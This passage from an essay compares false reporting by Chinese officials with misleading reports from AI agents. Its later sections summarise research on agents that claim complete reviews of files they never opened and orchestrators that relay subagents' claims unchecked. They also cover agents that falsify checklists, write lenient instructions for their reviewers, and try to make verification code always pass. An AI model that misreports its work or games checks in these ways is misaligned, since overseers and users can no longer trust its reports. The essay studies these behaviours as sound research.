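| Province | 115.8 | 121.6 | 21.6% |

Only the township saw the real figure. The figure that reaches the central government is almost 22% too high, though no level added more than 5%. If the central government suspects the province of adding the usual 5% and corrects for that, the result is still almost 16% too high. Getting any one level to report honestly would have the same effect.

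If every level adds the same 5% each year, reported growth stays accurate. If real output rises to 108 the following year, the centre receives a figure of 131.3, which is 8% more than the 121.6 reported the year before. Officials who want to report faster growth than they achieved must therefore exaggerate by a larger percentage each year, so a growth target is harder to meet with false figures than an output target.

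The worked example describes GDP figures less well than it describes figures that each level forwards without calculating its own. According to Ni and Jiang, GDP growth between 1999 and 2016 averaged 11.73% in city figures, 11.06% in provincial figures and 9.33% in national figures, so exaggeration was greatest at the bottom and smaller at each higher level. Each level has its own statistics office, and the national bureau does not simply add up what the provinces send.

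Layers of review can also do harm when the higher levels add nothing to the report they receive. In Kundulun, a district of Baotou in Inner Mongolia, contractors had already replaced the gas pipes in 15 housing estates. In May 2024 the district let a company forge a feasibility study, a design and a safety assessment that presented the finished work as a new project. District and city reviewers missed obvious signs of forgery, and the application passed level by level until it won 39.08 million yuan from special treasury bonds. Nobody visited the site during the investment review. In September 2025 officials paid out 22 million yuan without examining the supervision records, which the builder had also forged. Each approval probably made the next reviewer less inclined to look, because the file seemed to have been checked already.

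### Telling Mao what he wanted to hear

The worst known case of false reports in Chinese government began in 1958 with the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrial growth. The famine that followed killed between 16 and 30 million people. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, argue that exaggerated harvest reports kept the central government from recognising the famine for two years.

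The economist Canice Prendergast published a model of "yes men" in 1993. In the model, a supervisor has no objective measure of a worker's performance, and so grades the worker partly by whether the worker's report fits the supervisor's own opinion. The worker has some idea of that opinion and shades the report towards it. A rational supervisor expects this and allows for it, so decisions are not consistently biased in one direction. But the supervisor still loses information, because an agreeable report may reflect either the facts or the worker's wish to please.

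Mao made his opinions clear by promoting enthusiasts, removing cautious provincial leaders, and purging his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the campaign and its false reports. Local officials competed to announce record harvests. In July 1958 the record rice claim was 3,275 *jin* per *mu* in Fujian, about 25 tonnes per hectare. By 5 September, Guangdong was claiming about 450 tonnes per hectare.

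All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures exaggerated their total harvest for 1958. Shandong reported 50 million tonnes, four times its real harvest, while Jilin exaggerated by only 13%. Hebei, Anhui, Hubei and Jiangsu all reported exactly 22.5 million tonnes, though their real harvests ranged from 8.4 to 11.1 million, which suggests that they did not get the number by measuring their harvests.

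Beijing did allow for some exaggeration in the reports. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, gave Mao a harvest estimate of 425 million tonnes that was meant to be conservative, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The actual harvest was 200 million.

Even a discount that corrected the total would have misled Beijing about individual provinces. The 22 provinces together reported 417 million tonnes and harvested 186 million, so their reports added up to about 2.25 times the harvest. Dividing every report by 2.25 would have put Shandong's harvest at 22 million tonnes, when it was 12 million, and Jilin's at 2.7 million, when it was 5.3 million. A uniform discount penalises the province that exaggerates least and gives it a reason to exaggerate more next time.

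The central government acted as if grain were plentiful. In 1959 it reduced the area sown with grain by about a tenth and exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. About 4 million people starved in 1959 and 10 million in 1960.

To find out who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues looked at what each level of government did with the grain it controlled. Beijing decided how much each province had to send away, and provincial governments decided how much to return to hungry villages. In 1956, when floods damaged harvests, Beijing took about 0.3 tonnes less from a province for every tonne its harvest fell. In 1959 and 1960 it made no significant reduction for poor harvests. But in 1959 provincial governments returned about 0.15 tonnes more to the villages for every tonne lost. Beijing began to take less from the worst-hit provinces only in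 1961.

These findings show that the provinces knew and that Beijing did not respond, but they do not show that Beijing didn't know. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a few local reports of grain shortages reached Beijing in 1959. Beijing told the officials to find their own solutions, and some months later they reported that they had. Peng had also told Mao that reported yields were false, although he did not mention famine. Beijing therefore caused much of its own ignorance by punishing the people who could have corrected it.

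In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, Meng, Qian and Yared offer a different explanation. They find that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as people needed to survive, and that regions with more food per person suffered more deaths. They attribute this to a planning system that could not easily collect new information or respond to it. Fan and colleagues reply that the same system had responded to the floods of 1954 and 1956. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a slow system does more harm when the reports reaching it are false.

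The true figures existed all along in some places. Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them.

### Agents that claim to have read everything

AI agents' misleading reports also exist alongside a true record, the transcript, which researchers can read without waiting for anyone to hand it over. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used transcripts to build OverclaimBench. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs, each with 100 to 519 files to read. Each model did each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

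The test was lenient, since an agent got credit for a file if a single line found only in that file appeared in the results of its tool calls. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. A language model then read the final reports from those 774 incomplete reviews and judged 80.4% of them misleading, either because they claimed a complete review or because they did not mention the gap. Only claiming a complete review is overclaiming in the strict sense. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files to see what agents might miss by leaving material unread.

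| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Agent missed files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Agent missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Agent missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

The agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read only 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the unread ones the main gap in its report. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

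An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had listed and compiled all 221 modules of a payment service, but it had opened only 136 of them.

These rates come from tasks that Smyth and colleagues designed to be long and tedious, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made that family look worse. The models tested are also a generation old. Anthropic reports that its later Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. Within each family tested, however, when models left a review incomplete, the more capable ones were about as likely to mislead as the weaker ones.

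### When subagents do the reading

Smyth and colleagues used a further 1,200 runs to test whether delegation helps. Six models did the same five tasks, and were told to use subagents in half the runs and not to in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
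| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation clearly improved the work. Far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. But admissions of a gap fell more steeply, from 66 to 12, so a user of the delegating system was less likely to hear about a gap when there was one. The drop in admissions came mostly from the Claude models, since the GPT models rarely admitted a gap with or without delegation.

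One possible reason is that the orchestrator did not know about the gaps. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if any agent in the group had opened it, and they judged only the final report. If a subagent skips 20 files and reports that it read them all, an orchestrator that repeats this overclaims, even though nothing it received contradicts the claim. A city does the same when it passes on a county's false figure in good faith. The experiment does not show how often the orchestrator unknowingly repeated a false report, or how often it dropped a subagent's warning.

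Developers have seen orchestrators pass on claims without checking them. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found when GPT-5.6 was used for coding. Some orchestrators do check. In one release review, Claude Fable 5 had six subagents read 221 files, reported that it had verified every serious finding against the code, and caught all four planted defects.

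### False reports without a liar

Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent. This makes it easy to measure, but we can't tell from their results whether agents have anything like an official's motive. They suggest two ways training could produce the behaviour. Graders may have rewarded reports that looked complete, so that admitting a gap lowered the score. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, and so never learned to distinguish finishing a task from saying they had finished it. The first resembles the pressure on officials, but the second has no counterpart among officials who keep the real figures hidden.

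OpenAI favoured the first explanation for an earlier model, o3. It attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for honestly admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. Training a model to admit that it failed an impossible task may not teach it to be honest about tedious work.

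One finding does resemble a subordinate telling a superior what he wants to hear, though the model had no one to please. When a model was given a single flawed proof and asked to approve it, the runs that approved it restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reported the version it expected. Provincial officials skewed their reports towards what Mao hoped for, whereas the model may have skewed its report towards the usual form of such proofs. Changing the rewards might have made the officials more accurate, but it would not necessarily stop a model from mistaking a flawed proof for the familiar one.

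Once the work is done, the information gap is much easier to close for AI agents than for officials. Smyth and colleagues could compare every report with a transcript, while Fan and colleagues had to use grain shipments to infer, decades later, what provinces had known. The orchestrator also has no score to protect and no official to shield, so it is more independent in that respect than Cangzhou was, although it may miss the same errors as its subagents.

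Smyth and colleagues could also run each task 20 times and count the false reports, whereas Ni and Jiang had to estimate exaggeration from a single history of each city. Ni and Jiang's findings about age and terms of office do not apply to agents. It is an open question whether false reports grow as they pass through several levels of agents, because OverclaimBench measured only the report that reached the user. They might grow, as in the township example, or each orchestrator might discount what it receives, as China's national statistics bureau has done with the provinces' GDP figures.

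## Telling real work from work done for show

A report can match the record in every detail even if the work it describes achieved almost nothing. For example, the Hubei officials whose poverty work was a banquet did hold it, so comparing their report with the record would not reveal the problem. Catching cosmetic compliance requires checking what the work changed.

Chinese officials call work done for show formalism. In The China Project's *The performative state of China's environmental governance*, a 2022 interview, the political scientist Iza Ding explains that the Party borrowed the term from the Soviets and has used it since at least the 1940s to criticise people who put form ahead of substance. Xi Jinping began a campaign against formalism in 2018 or 2019, and Ding and Michael Thompson-Brusstar found a steep rise in critical mentions of it in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper.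 Officials use the word loosely, though. The notice on formalism that Xinhua published in November 2026 also covers forged bank records and invented postal revenue, which are falsification.

### Suning's 17 investors

Suning county counted token shareholders as 17 outside investment projects, which is a borderline case between real work and work done for show. Some of the shareholders had paid in 1,000 yuan for a 0.02% stake in a company. If that was the full price of the stake, the company's registered capital was 5 million yuan, and others contributed the remaining 4,999,000.

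Whether the county falsified anything depends on what it reported. It could truthfully say that a company had an investor from another province, but not that the company had brought in 5 million yuan from there, which the company's share register would disprove. The Xinhua notice gives the number of projects but not the sums the county claimed. It treats the case as data falsification, which is reasonable because hardly anyone would call a 1,000-yuan stake an investment project.

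For someone designing a check, however, the case belongs with cosmetic compliance. An inspector who confirmed only that all 17 shareholders existed and had paid would have passed every project. The inspector would also have needed to ask how much money had arrived and what the company had done with it. A minimum investment would have stopped the 1,000-yuan stakes, but the county could then have looked for investors willing to put in a larger sum and take it out again, much as Nanning passed the same money in a loop.

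### Why a supervisor helps to hide a failure

Cangzhou, the city that oversees Suning, neglected to verify the results it graded, but the notice does not accuse it of helping Suning hide anything. Zhou set out to explain why a supervising office would go further and collude with the office below it, drawing on fieldwork in a township in northern China and on press reports.

One township official described how local governments handled family-planning inspections. When the province sent a team, the city, county and township worked together against it, and the county and township did the same when the city sent one. Officials phoned ahead with the inspectors' route and licence plate. Village cadres watched the roads from early morning, and when they saw the team coming, the village moved out any babies whose births had broken the rules.

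A county has several reasons to join in. Under the joint responsibility rule, supervising officials share the penalty when inspectors find a serious problem below them. County officials also know better than the province how hard the target was to meet, and they understand both sides of an inspection, because those who receive the province's inspectors one day may inspect the townships the next. Before the main holidays, township officials spent much of their time preparing presents for the offices that would later inspect their work. An official who refused to take part would have nowhere else to go, since most local officials spend their whole careers in one county.

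Zhou argues that stronger incentives make these alliances stronger. He gives no formula, but a simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a township has failed, and the county loses *J* points if it reports the failure. Hiding it takes effort worth *c*. With probability *p* the province finds out anyway, and the county then loses *J* plus a further *K* for the deception. The county does better by hiding the failure when

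*c* + *p*(*J* + *K*) < *J*.

Let *c* = 1, *p* = 0.1 and *K* = 10. If the penalty for failure is 2, the county reports the failure because hiding it has an expected loss of 2.2. If the province raises the penalty to 5, the expected loss from hiding rises only to 2.5, so the county helps the township hide the failure. To make the county report again, the province has to get better at detecting hidden failures. At *p* = 0.5, the expected loss from hiding would be 8.5, more than the penalty of 5 for a reported failure.

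The calculation leaves out that a higher penalty also gives the county a reason to prevent failures. That helps only if the target is achievable, and Zhou's officials complained that many were not. "Sometimes they ask you to take down the moon for them in three days," one said. A target can also give an office a reason to allow some failures. One township had two full-time family-planning staff and paid about twenty temporary ones from fines. It needed two or three violations a year, worth 200,000 to 300,000 yuan, to keep the temporary staff.

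When officials collude, they can protect sensible decisions along with theft. In one village, an underfunded government road project left large debts. The village repaid creditors with money meant for returning sloping fields to forest, and the township quietly supported this. Some village cadres also took part of the money for themselves. When higher authorities investigated, county and township officials tried to cover up the whole affair. A serious inquiry into the theft would have halted the road and removed the village's leaders.

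O'Brien (2010), in *How Authoritarian Rule Works*, objects to treating collusion as a breakdown. He argues that Beijing has long known about it and uses periodic crackdowns to limit it, not to end it. He also notes that Zhou plays down plain greed. Zhou himself suggests that much collusion may be useful local adaptation. Zhou and Sui (2025), in *What Can the Research on Chinese Bureaucracy Do for Organization Theory?*, add that whether collusion is a breakdown depends on whose organisation one is studying. A county that bends the rules is a disobedient agent of the central government, but if the county is the organisation, its officials are working together to cope with outside demands.

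Zhou shows convincingly how collusion works, but has only weak evidence of how common it is. Zhou says collusion grew as incentives tightened, but does not count cases before and after.

### Officials who cannot deliver

Work can look as if it was done for show even when nobody intended that. In *A Behavioral Model of “Muddling Through” in the Chinese Bureaucracy*, Zhou, Lian and colleagues (2013) studied how a city environmental protection bureau carried out the 2006–2010 five-year plan. They describe officials who react to several pressures at once, keep changing course and settle for short-term gains. *“Muddling Through” in the Chinese Bureaucracy* (2022), a later chapter on the same pattern, attributes it to conflicting demands on local officials. If such a bureau starts a campaign and then drops it, the campaign may look staged even though the officials only moved on to the next order.

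Zhou, Lian and colleagues offer muddling through as an alternative to the view that officials compete for promotion. Their study covers only one bureau, so it can't establish how common muddling through is. The two views may also be similar, since an official who juggles the targets of several superiors is still responding to incentives.

Other officials put on a show because they lack the power to do anything else. Ding spent five months in the environmental protection bureau of a prosperous coastal city she calls Lakeville. She had chosen it as her example of a bureau that really protected the environment. Its staff had master's degrees and doctorates and carried tablets linked to a central database. But only the city government and the levels above it could close a factory or impose a large fine.

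But they could be kind. Ding recounts that they served tea to people who came to complain. They had orders to keep callers on the line until the callers were satisfied, even when the trouble was a neighbour's cooking or an unhappy marriage. Staff who seemed unresponsive could lose their jobs. In a review of Ding's book *The Performative State*, Arantes writes that they also went on night inspections, worked long overtime and took care over what they wore and ate in public, for fear that someone would accuse them of corruption online.

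Ding calls this performative governance in her 2020 article of the same name. It occurs when a bureau has little capacity, meaning resources and authority, but faces strong public scrutiny.

| | Little public scrutiny | Strong public scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capacity** | Inert: does little | Performative: shows concern |
| **High capacity** | Paternalistic: acts as it sees fit | Substantive: delivers results |

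Owen (2023), in *The Performative State*, another review of the book, reports Ding's finding that media coverage of such efforts was associated with somewhat higher public approval of the local environmental agency. The main difficulty, which Owen points out and Ding acknowledges, is that a performance can look exactly like real work from outside. Ding took months to conclude that Lakeville's intensive monitoring was doing very little to improve the air. She also applies the idea to polluted water in Flint in the United States, Covid-19 in Wuhan and coastal pollution in Vietnam, but she did no comparable fieldwork in those places, and Owen questions whether they show the same thing.

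The findings from Lakeville may also be out of date. Environmental bureaus have gained power since a reorganisation in 2018, although Ding's later interviews suggested that real enforcement was still sporadic.

### What an evaluator can look for

Most evaluators have a day or two rather than the five months Ding had, but they can start with the score sheet. One county's family-planning plan gave 200 of its 1,000 points for meeting the fertility target and 130 for the chief official's personal involvement. Points for involvement reward activity, so an evaluator should ask which result each activity should have changed and whether it did. Night inspections of factories, for example, should eventually lead to cleaner air.

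The dates of the work can reveal more than the amount. Suning's shareholders joined just before assessments, which a list of their joining dates would have shown. Honest people also rush before a deadline, so it helps to check whether the work continues afterwards. In one of Zhou's examples, small coal mines that inspectors had closed were running again the day after the inspectors left.

Paperwork that grows while results stay flat is another warning sign, but the evaluators may have caused it. Zhou and Sui describe how, early in the family-planning policy, local governments faced monthly reports, quarterly statistics, a mid-year inspection and an annual ranking. During the month of the Beijing Olympics, the township in Zhou's study received dozens of inspection teams and had to look after more than a dozen visiting officials every day. Satisfying inspectors took less effort than carrying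 out the policies, so local officials turned their attention to the inspectors.

All these signs could also appear in an office like Lakeville's, where the staff worked hard but lacked the power to succeed. Before accusing an office of working for show, an evaluator should find out what it had the authority to do. Punishing Lakeville's staff for dirty air would probably have led to more tea and night inspections.

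### Agents that try to look successful

AI agents can also produce work that looks better than it is. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking, meaning the agent tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of its other objectives. His account rests mainly on his own experience giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks that were hard to check.

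In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow step. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The agent reported that it had taken an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility, which was true but made unfinished work sound careful. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, the agent said it had not. A simple check would have been to delete the old functions and see whether the program still ran.

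Greenblatt also describes reports with long lists of completed steps and neat tick marks that gave little indication of whether the task was done. Agents wrote narrow tests that were likely to pass and avoided testing the whole program. When a reviewer pointed out that an experiment did not follow the instructions, the agent often kept it and invented a purpose for it, such as serving as a control.

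Heavier checking also produced formalism. Greenblatt gave agents a checklist to complete before they could stop. Opus 4.5 skipped steps, cited time limits that did not exist and sometimes falsified the checklist by declaring it finished when it was not. Opus 4.6 took a very thorough version of the checklist more seriously, but spent so long on unproductive steps that its work got worse overall. The township that hosted dozens of inspection teams had much the same problem.

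Greenblatt attributes the behaviour mainly to training in which graders rewarded work that only looked good, which would make it a mix of learned habits rather than a deliberate plan to deceive. Greenblatt acknowledges that some of the failures may also reflect a lack of ability. People who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming probably see far fewer of them. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year, but expected it to last on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work is.

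Other evidence makes it unlikely that Greenblatt was just unlucky. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces the written reasoning of OpenAI models during training. One model considered making a verification function "always return true", so that the code would pass its test without verifying anything. Greenblatt cites Anthropic's own testing, in which its Mythos Preview model cheated on impossible tasks about 20% of the time despite clear instructions not to. Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. This figure is not the share of all sessions that contained a false report.

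None of these figures measures padding or irrelevant activity. Developers could measure padding in code review fairly easily by counting how many of an agent's comments led someone to change the code.

### Do orchestrators cover for their subagents?

The closest thing to collusion in Greenblatt's account is that agents sometimes gave reviewer subagents they had started instructions that led to lenient reviews. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to the same habit of playing down problems. Unlike in Zhou's alliances, the agent under review writes the reviewer's instructions, and the reviewer need not know that anyone wants a lenient verdict. Reviewers caught more cheating when their instructions named the kind to look for, which is a good reason for the person who wants the review to write the instructions.

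In another case, several agents had worked separately to raise a score, and Greenblatt asked another agent to merge their approaches. One approach was blatant cheating. The merging agent did not point this out until asked, and then it did so immediately. Its summary contained enough detail for a careful reader to notice the cheating, so this was closer to a failure to warn than to a cover-up.

Neither case shows an agreement to hide a failure, and Greenblatt gives no rates for either. An orchestrator that relays its subagents' claims without checking them resembles Cangzhou, which did not check either. The agents in the July 2026 incident worked together to deceive a scorer, but they were not an orchestrator and its subagents. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that copies of a model could develop coordinated, long-term aims through shared context or other channels.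 This warning is a conjecture, not a report of orchestrators protecting subagents.

Joint responsibility could have a counterpart in training, even though subagents give no presents and have no careers to protect. If developers reward every agent in a tree when a grader scores the final answer highly, an orchestrator may lose reward by passing on a subagent's admission that it did not finish. It might then learn to leave such admissions out. A researcher could test this inference from Zhou's argument by giving an orchestrator a report in which a subagent admits to reading only seven of 12 files, and counting how often the admission reaches the user. Comparing orchestrators trained with and without the shared reward would show whether the reward was responsible.

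## Finding false reports in the data

Researchers who study false reports in China can rarely watch an inspection or read a county's ledgers, but they can look for signs of falsification in published figures. Their two main tests are to check whether too many results only just meet a target and to compare reported results with figures that the reporting officials do not control.

### Too many narrow passes

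If cities ignored their growth targets, about as many would narrowly miss them as narrowly meet them. Economists use the term "bunching" for an excess of results just on the passing side of a target.

To test for it, a researcher subtracts each city's target from its reported growth, sorts the differences into equal intervals and counts the cities in each. The researcher then uses the counts further from the target to estimate how many cities would be close to it if it made no difference. Suppose 100 cities produce these counts:

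| Reported growth minus target (percentage points) | Cities | Expected without a target |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to −1 | 5 | |
| −1 to −0.5 | 9 | |
| −0.5 to just under 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 0 to just under 0.5 | 24 | 15 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 18 | |
| 1 to 1.5 | 17 | |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14 | |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10 | |

A straight line between the neighbouring counts of 9 and 18 predicts that 12 cities would just miss their target and 15 would just meet it. (Published studies fit a more flexible curve to many more intervals.) Nine more cities than expected just met their target and nine fewer just missed it, so nine seem to have moved from the second group to the first. The excess is 9 ÷ 15, or 60% of the expected number. If each of the 27 cities near the target had a 15-in-27 chance of meeting it, 24 or more would do so only about once in 4,500 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the excess.

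The shortage of cities just below their targets is as important to the test as the excess just above, because cities that forecast their growth accurately when setting targets would land close to them on both sides. Rounding also complicates the test, because cities that round their growth to whole numbers will match a target of 8% exactly more often than they otherwise would.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP management to meet or beat growth targets*, found that Chinese cities just met their growth targets about five times as often as they just missed them, and provinces about four times as often. The pattern was stronger where leaders had been in office longer, had no political connections to higher-level officials or controlled more resources. An earlier draft with the same title (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2014) put the ratio for cities at almost ten, with 118 narrow passes and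 12 narrow misses between 2002 and 2012. With so few misses, another 12 would have halved the ratio, so it is much safer to conclude that results bunch just above targets than to rely on the exact size of the effect.

*Growth at the Margin* (Chen, 2025) also found strong bunching among 339 cities over about two decades, and adjusting for round numbers hardly reduced it. Chen reports an excess of 1.56 at the target and interprets it as 56% more cities than expected. But the paper's formula divides only the extra cities by the expected number, as in the example above, so 1.56 would mean 156% more.

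When a target is a maximum, the bunching should appear just below it. In a 2017 paper, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied a programme that from 2004 gave each province ceilings for several kinds of accidental death. Exceeding a ceiling could block officials' promotion. In each category, far fewer reported totals fell just above the ceiling than just below it, which suggests that officials had manipulated the count. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials incentives to improve safety. The incentives may have saved lives, but the evidence comes from the same possibly manipulated reports.

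### Blue-sky days

Between 2001 and 2010, the central government judged cities partly by their number of "blue-sky days", on which an air pollution index stayed at 100 or below, so a city had an incentive to report a reading of 103 as 99. In *Turning a Blind Eye?* (2018), Ghanem, Shen and Zhang used daily readings from 111 cities to estimate how often this happened. They worked out what the readings near the cut-off should have looked like and compared this with what the cities reported.

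On average, cities had manipulated about 3.1% of their blue-sky days, or 8.5 days a year. The true figure could be higher, because the method detects only readings that were slightly above the cut-off. It would miss a city that reported 99 on a day when the index was really 180. An earlier study by Ghanem and Zhang had found signs of manipulation in about half the cities.

A city produces 365 daily readings a year but only one annual growth figure, so Ghanem and colleagues could estimate manipulation for each city and year and compare the officials in charge. Cities manipulated readings on about 2.4 more days a year when their Party secretary had attended an elite university. The researchers suggest that these secretaries had better promotion prospects and so more to gain. No characteristic of the mayors predicted manipulation, perhaps because a mayor would be unlikely to falsify readings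 without the Party secretary's consent.

### Cheating or a late push?

A city can also narrowly meet its target without falsifying its figures. If it is slightly behind in October, it may press its factories to produce more before the year ends. Goods count as output in China's accounts when a factory makes them, even if they go straight into a warehouse, so the city can reach its target without anyone buying more.

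Chen tested for this by combining surveys of manufacturers' finances with records of their energy use and pollution, which a different agency collects. When a city reached its growth target, its firms' stocks of unsold goods jumped by about 6% and their sales by about 4%. Their total energy use jumped by about 7% and their total pollution by about 10%.

Chen separates real output from false output by assuming that inventing output uses no energy. For example, if reported output jumps by 10%, and the extra energy used would normally go with an 8.5% jump, then 85% of the increase is real. Chen's estimates of the real share range from about 85 to 90% for all firms together. By industry, they range from around 95% on most measures for products such as cement and glass to between 25 and 35% for general machinery. A low figure may mean more falsification, or only that energy use is a poor guide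 to output in that industry.

These results show that bunching alone does not prove falsification, but they probably overstate how much of the bunching is honest. Chen controls for each city's long-term trend but not for each year's national conditions. In a boom, cities meet their targets more easily and factories use more energy, whether or not officials apply pressure. The estimate also covers only what firms reported, and a local statistics office could have inflated the city's total afterwards. A city could then have met its target with a false figure even if its factories reported honestly.

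Evidence on promotion suggests much more falsification. *Mayors' Promotion Incentives and Subnational-level GDP Manipulation in China* (Zeng and Zhou, 2023) compared mayors aged 57 or younger, who could still win promotion, with mayors who had just become too old for it. Before 2013, the younger group reported growth 3.4 percentage points higher, but their cities showed almost no difference in night-time light, electricity use or the number of new firms. Government spending did not rise either, which makes a late push for real growth less likely.

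Comparing the same mayor at 57 and at 58 gave similar results, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the gap. Zeng and Zhou also showed that a change of 1.5 points in real growth was detectable in night-time light, so an extra 3 points of real growth should have been visible. The gap disappeared after 2013, when growth counted for less in evaluations.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Chen studies what happens at the target, while Zeng and Zhou study what happens when a mayor can no longer win promotion. Officials can both push factories to produce more and invent figures. In their 2014 draft, Lv and colleagues found signs of both, although false figures seemed to explain most of the bunching. Their evidence of real effort was that bunching tended to be significant where public spending or bank lending had risen sharply.

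### Figures that officials cannot easily change

A good comparison figure rises and falls with the real result and is difficult or expensive for reporting officials to alter. Value-added tax meets both requirements fairly well. Chinese industrial firms paid it on the difference between their sales and their purchases, at a standard rate of 17%, and most of the money went to the central government. A city that inflated its tax receipts to match false output would therefore have had to send Beijing real money. Nanning, by contrast, could pass fees in a loop because it kept control of the cash.

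The tax authorities can also check firms against each other, because one firm's sale is another firm's purchase. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that a national computer network has made such checks possible since 2005. If evasion does not increase and tax rules do not change much, revenue from the tax should grow about as fast as industrial output.

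After 2007, tax revenue from industry grew more slowly than official industrial output. Between 2009 and 2016, the revenue rose by about 5.3% a year, while output rose 3.4 percentage points faster. Chen and colleagues concluded that China's economy grew about 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than reported between 2010 and 2016. Over six years, that would leave the economy roughly a tenth smaller than the official growth rates implied.

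They also checked this with a separate method. They measured how local GDP moved with indicators such as night-time light, electricity use, rail freight and trade before 2008, then used that relationship to estimate GDP in later years. The corrections were similar, and the two methods largely agreed on which provinces had overstated their figures most. This agreement is stronger evidence than either method alone, because a change in tax rules would not alter the amount of night-time light that satellites record.

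The national statistics bureau already corrects local figures, using its own surveys, censuses and records such as vehicle registrations. From the mid-2000s the provinces' figures added up to about 5% more than the national total, and all of the gap came from industry. Chen and colleagues found that the bureau's corrections were roughly adequate until 2007 or 2008, but then stayed about the same size while local exaggeration grew.

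Comparing reports with an independent measure can also show what superiors are rewarding. In the one-child policy study by Suárez Serrato and colleagues, mayors' reported results predicted their promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not.

### Is China's growth overstated or understated?

Other researchers using independent measures reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Chen and colleagues. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) found no sign of the sharp contraction that some observers suspected in late 2015, and its evidence was consistent with growth above the official rate. *Chinese Economic Growth Doesn't Appear Overstated* (Clark, Dawson and colleagues, 2017), a summary of related work, reported that their estimates since 2012 had never been appreciably below the official rate and in many years had been above it.

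VoxEU's *Measuring and mis-measuring Chinese growth* uses night-time light to decide how much to trust other indicators, including electricity use, rail freight and bank lending, which make up the informal Li Keqiang index, named after a former premier. Errors in satellite readings are unrelated to errors in Chinese economic statistics, so an indicator that moves closely with the light is probably tracking real activity and deserves more weight.

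Both conclusions depend on how closely growth tracks another measure, tax revenue or bank lending, and that relationship may have changed. If firms evaded more tax after 2008, Chen and colleagues would mistake evasion for false growth. They examined several changes in the tax rules and found them too small or too early to explain the gap, but hidden evasion is harder to rule out. Clark's team used bank lending as a sign of growth, but lending also rises when local governments borrow to meet targets, and the team warned about China's heavy reliance on credit. Tax records and a separate set of indicators agree, which makes the case for overstatement slightly stronger for 2010 to 2016 but doesn't settle the dispute.

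These comparisons would miss some kinds of exaggeration. *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures*, published by the San Francisco Fed in 2013, found that the 2012 slowdown in reported growth fitted the usual relationship with other indicators. But it warned that if officials had always exaggerated by the same amount, the exaggeration would be built into that relationship. Chinese authorities had also produced all the domestic indicators, so the bank turned to foreign data. For *How Severe Is China's Slowdown?*, published in 2019, its researchers chose eight Chinese indicators that together best tracked other countries' recorded exports to China. Chinese officials cannot alter foreign customs records, although exports to China are a poor measure of services.

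Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve noted in *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (2025) that a target of about 5% looked high for an economy with a long property slump and little inflation, which had revived doubts about the official data. Yicai's *Can We Really Believe China's GDP Numbers?* (2025) reported in December 2025 that growth was on course to reach 5%, although economists surveyed in January had expected 4.5%. A bunching test needs far more data than one national result a year.

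Researchers disagree much less about local figures than about national ones. Several provincial governments have admitted inflating their figures, and the national statistics bureau corrects local data because it expects exaggeration. The national growth figure could be accurate even if many city governments falsify theirs.

### What the tests can show about one official

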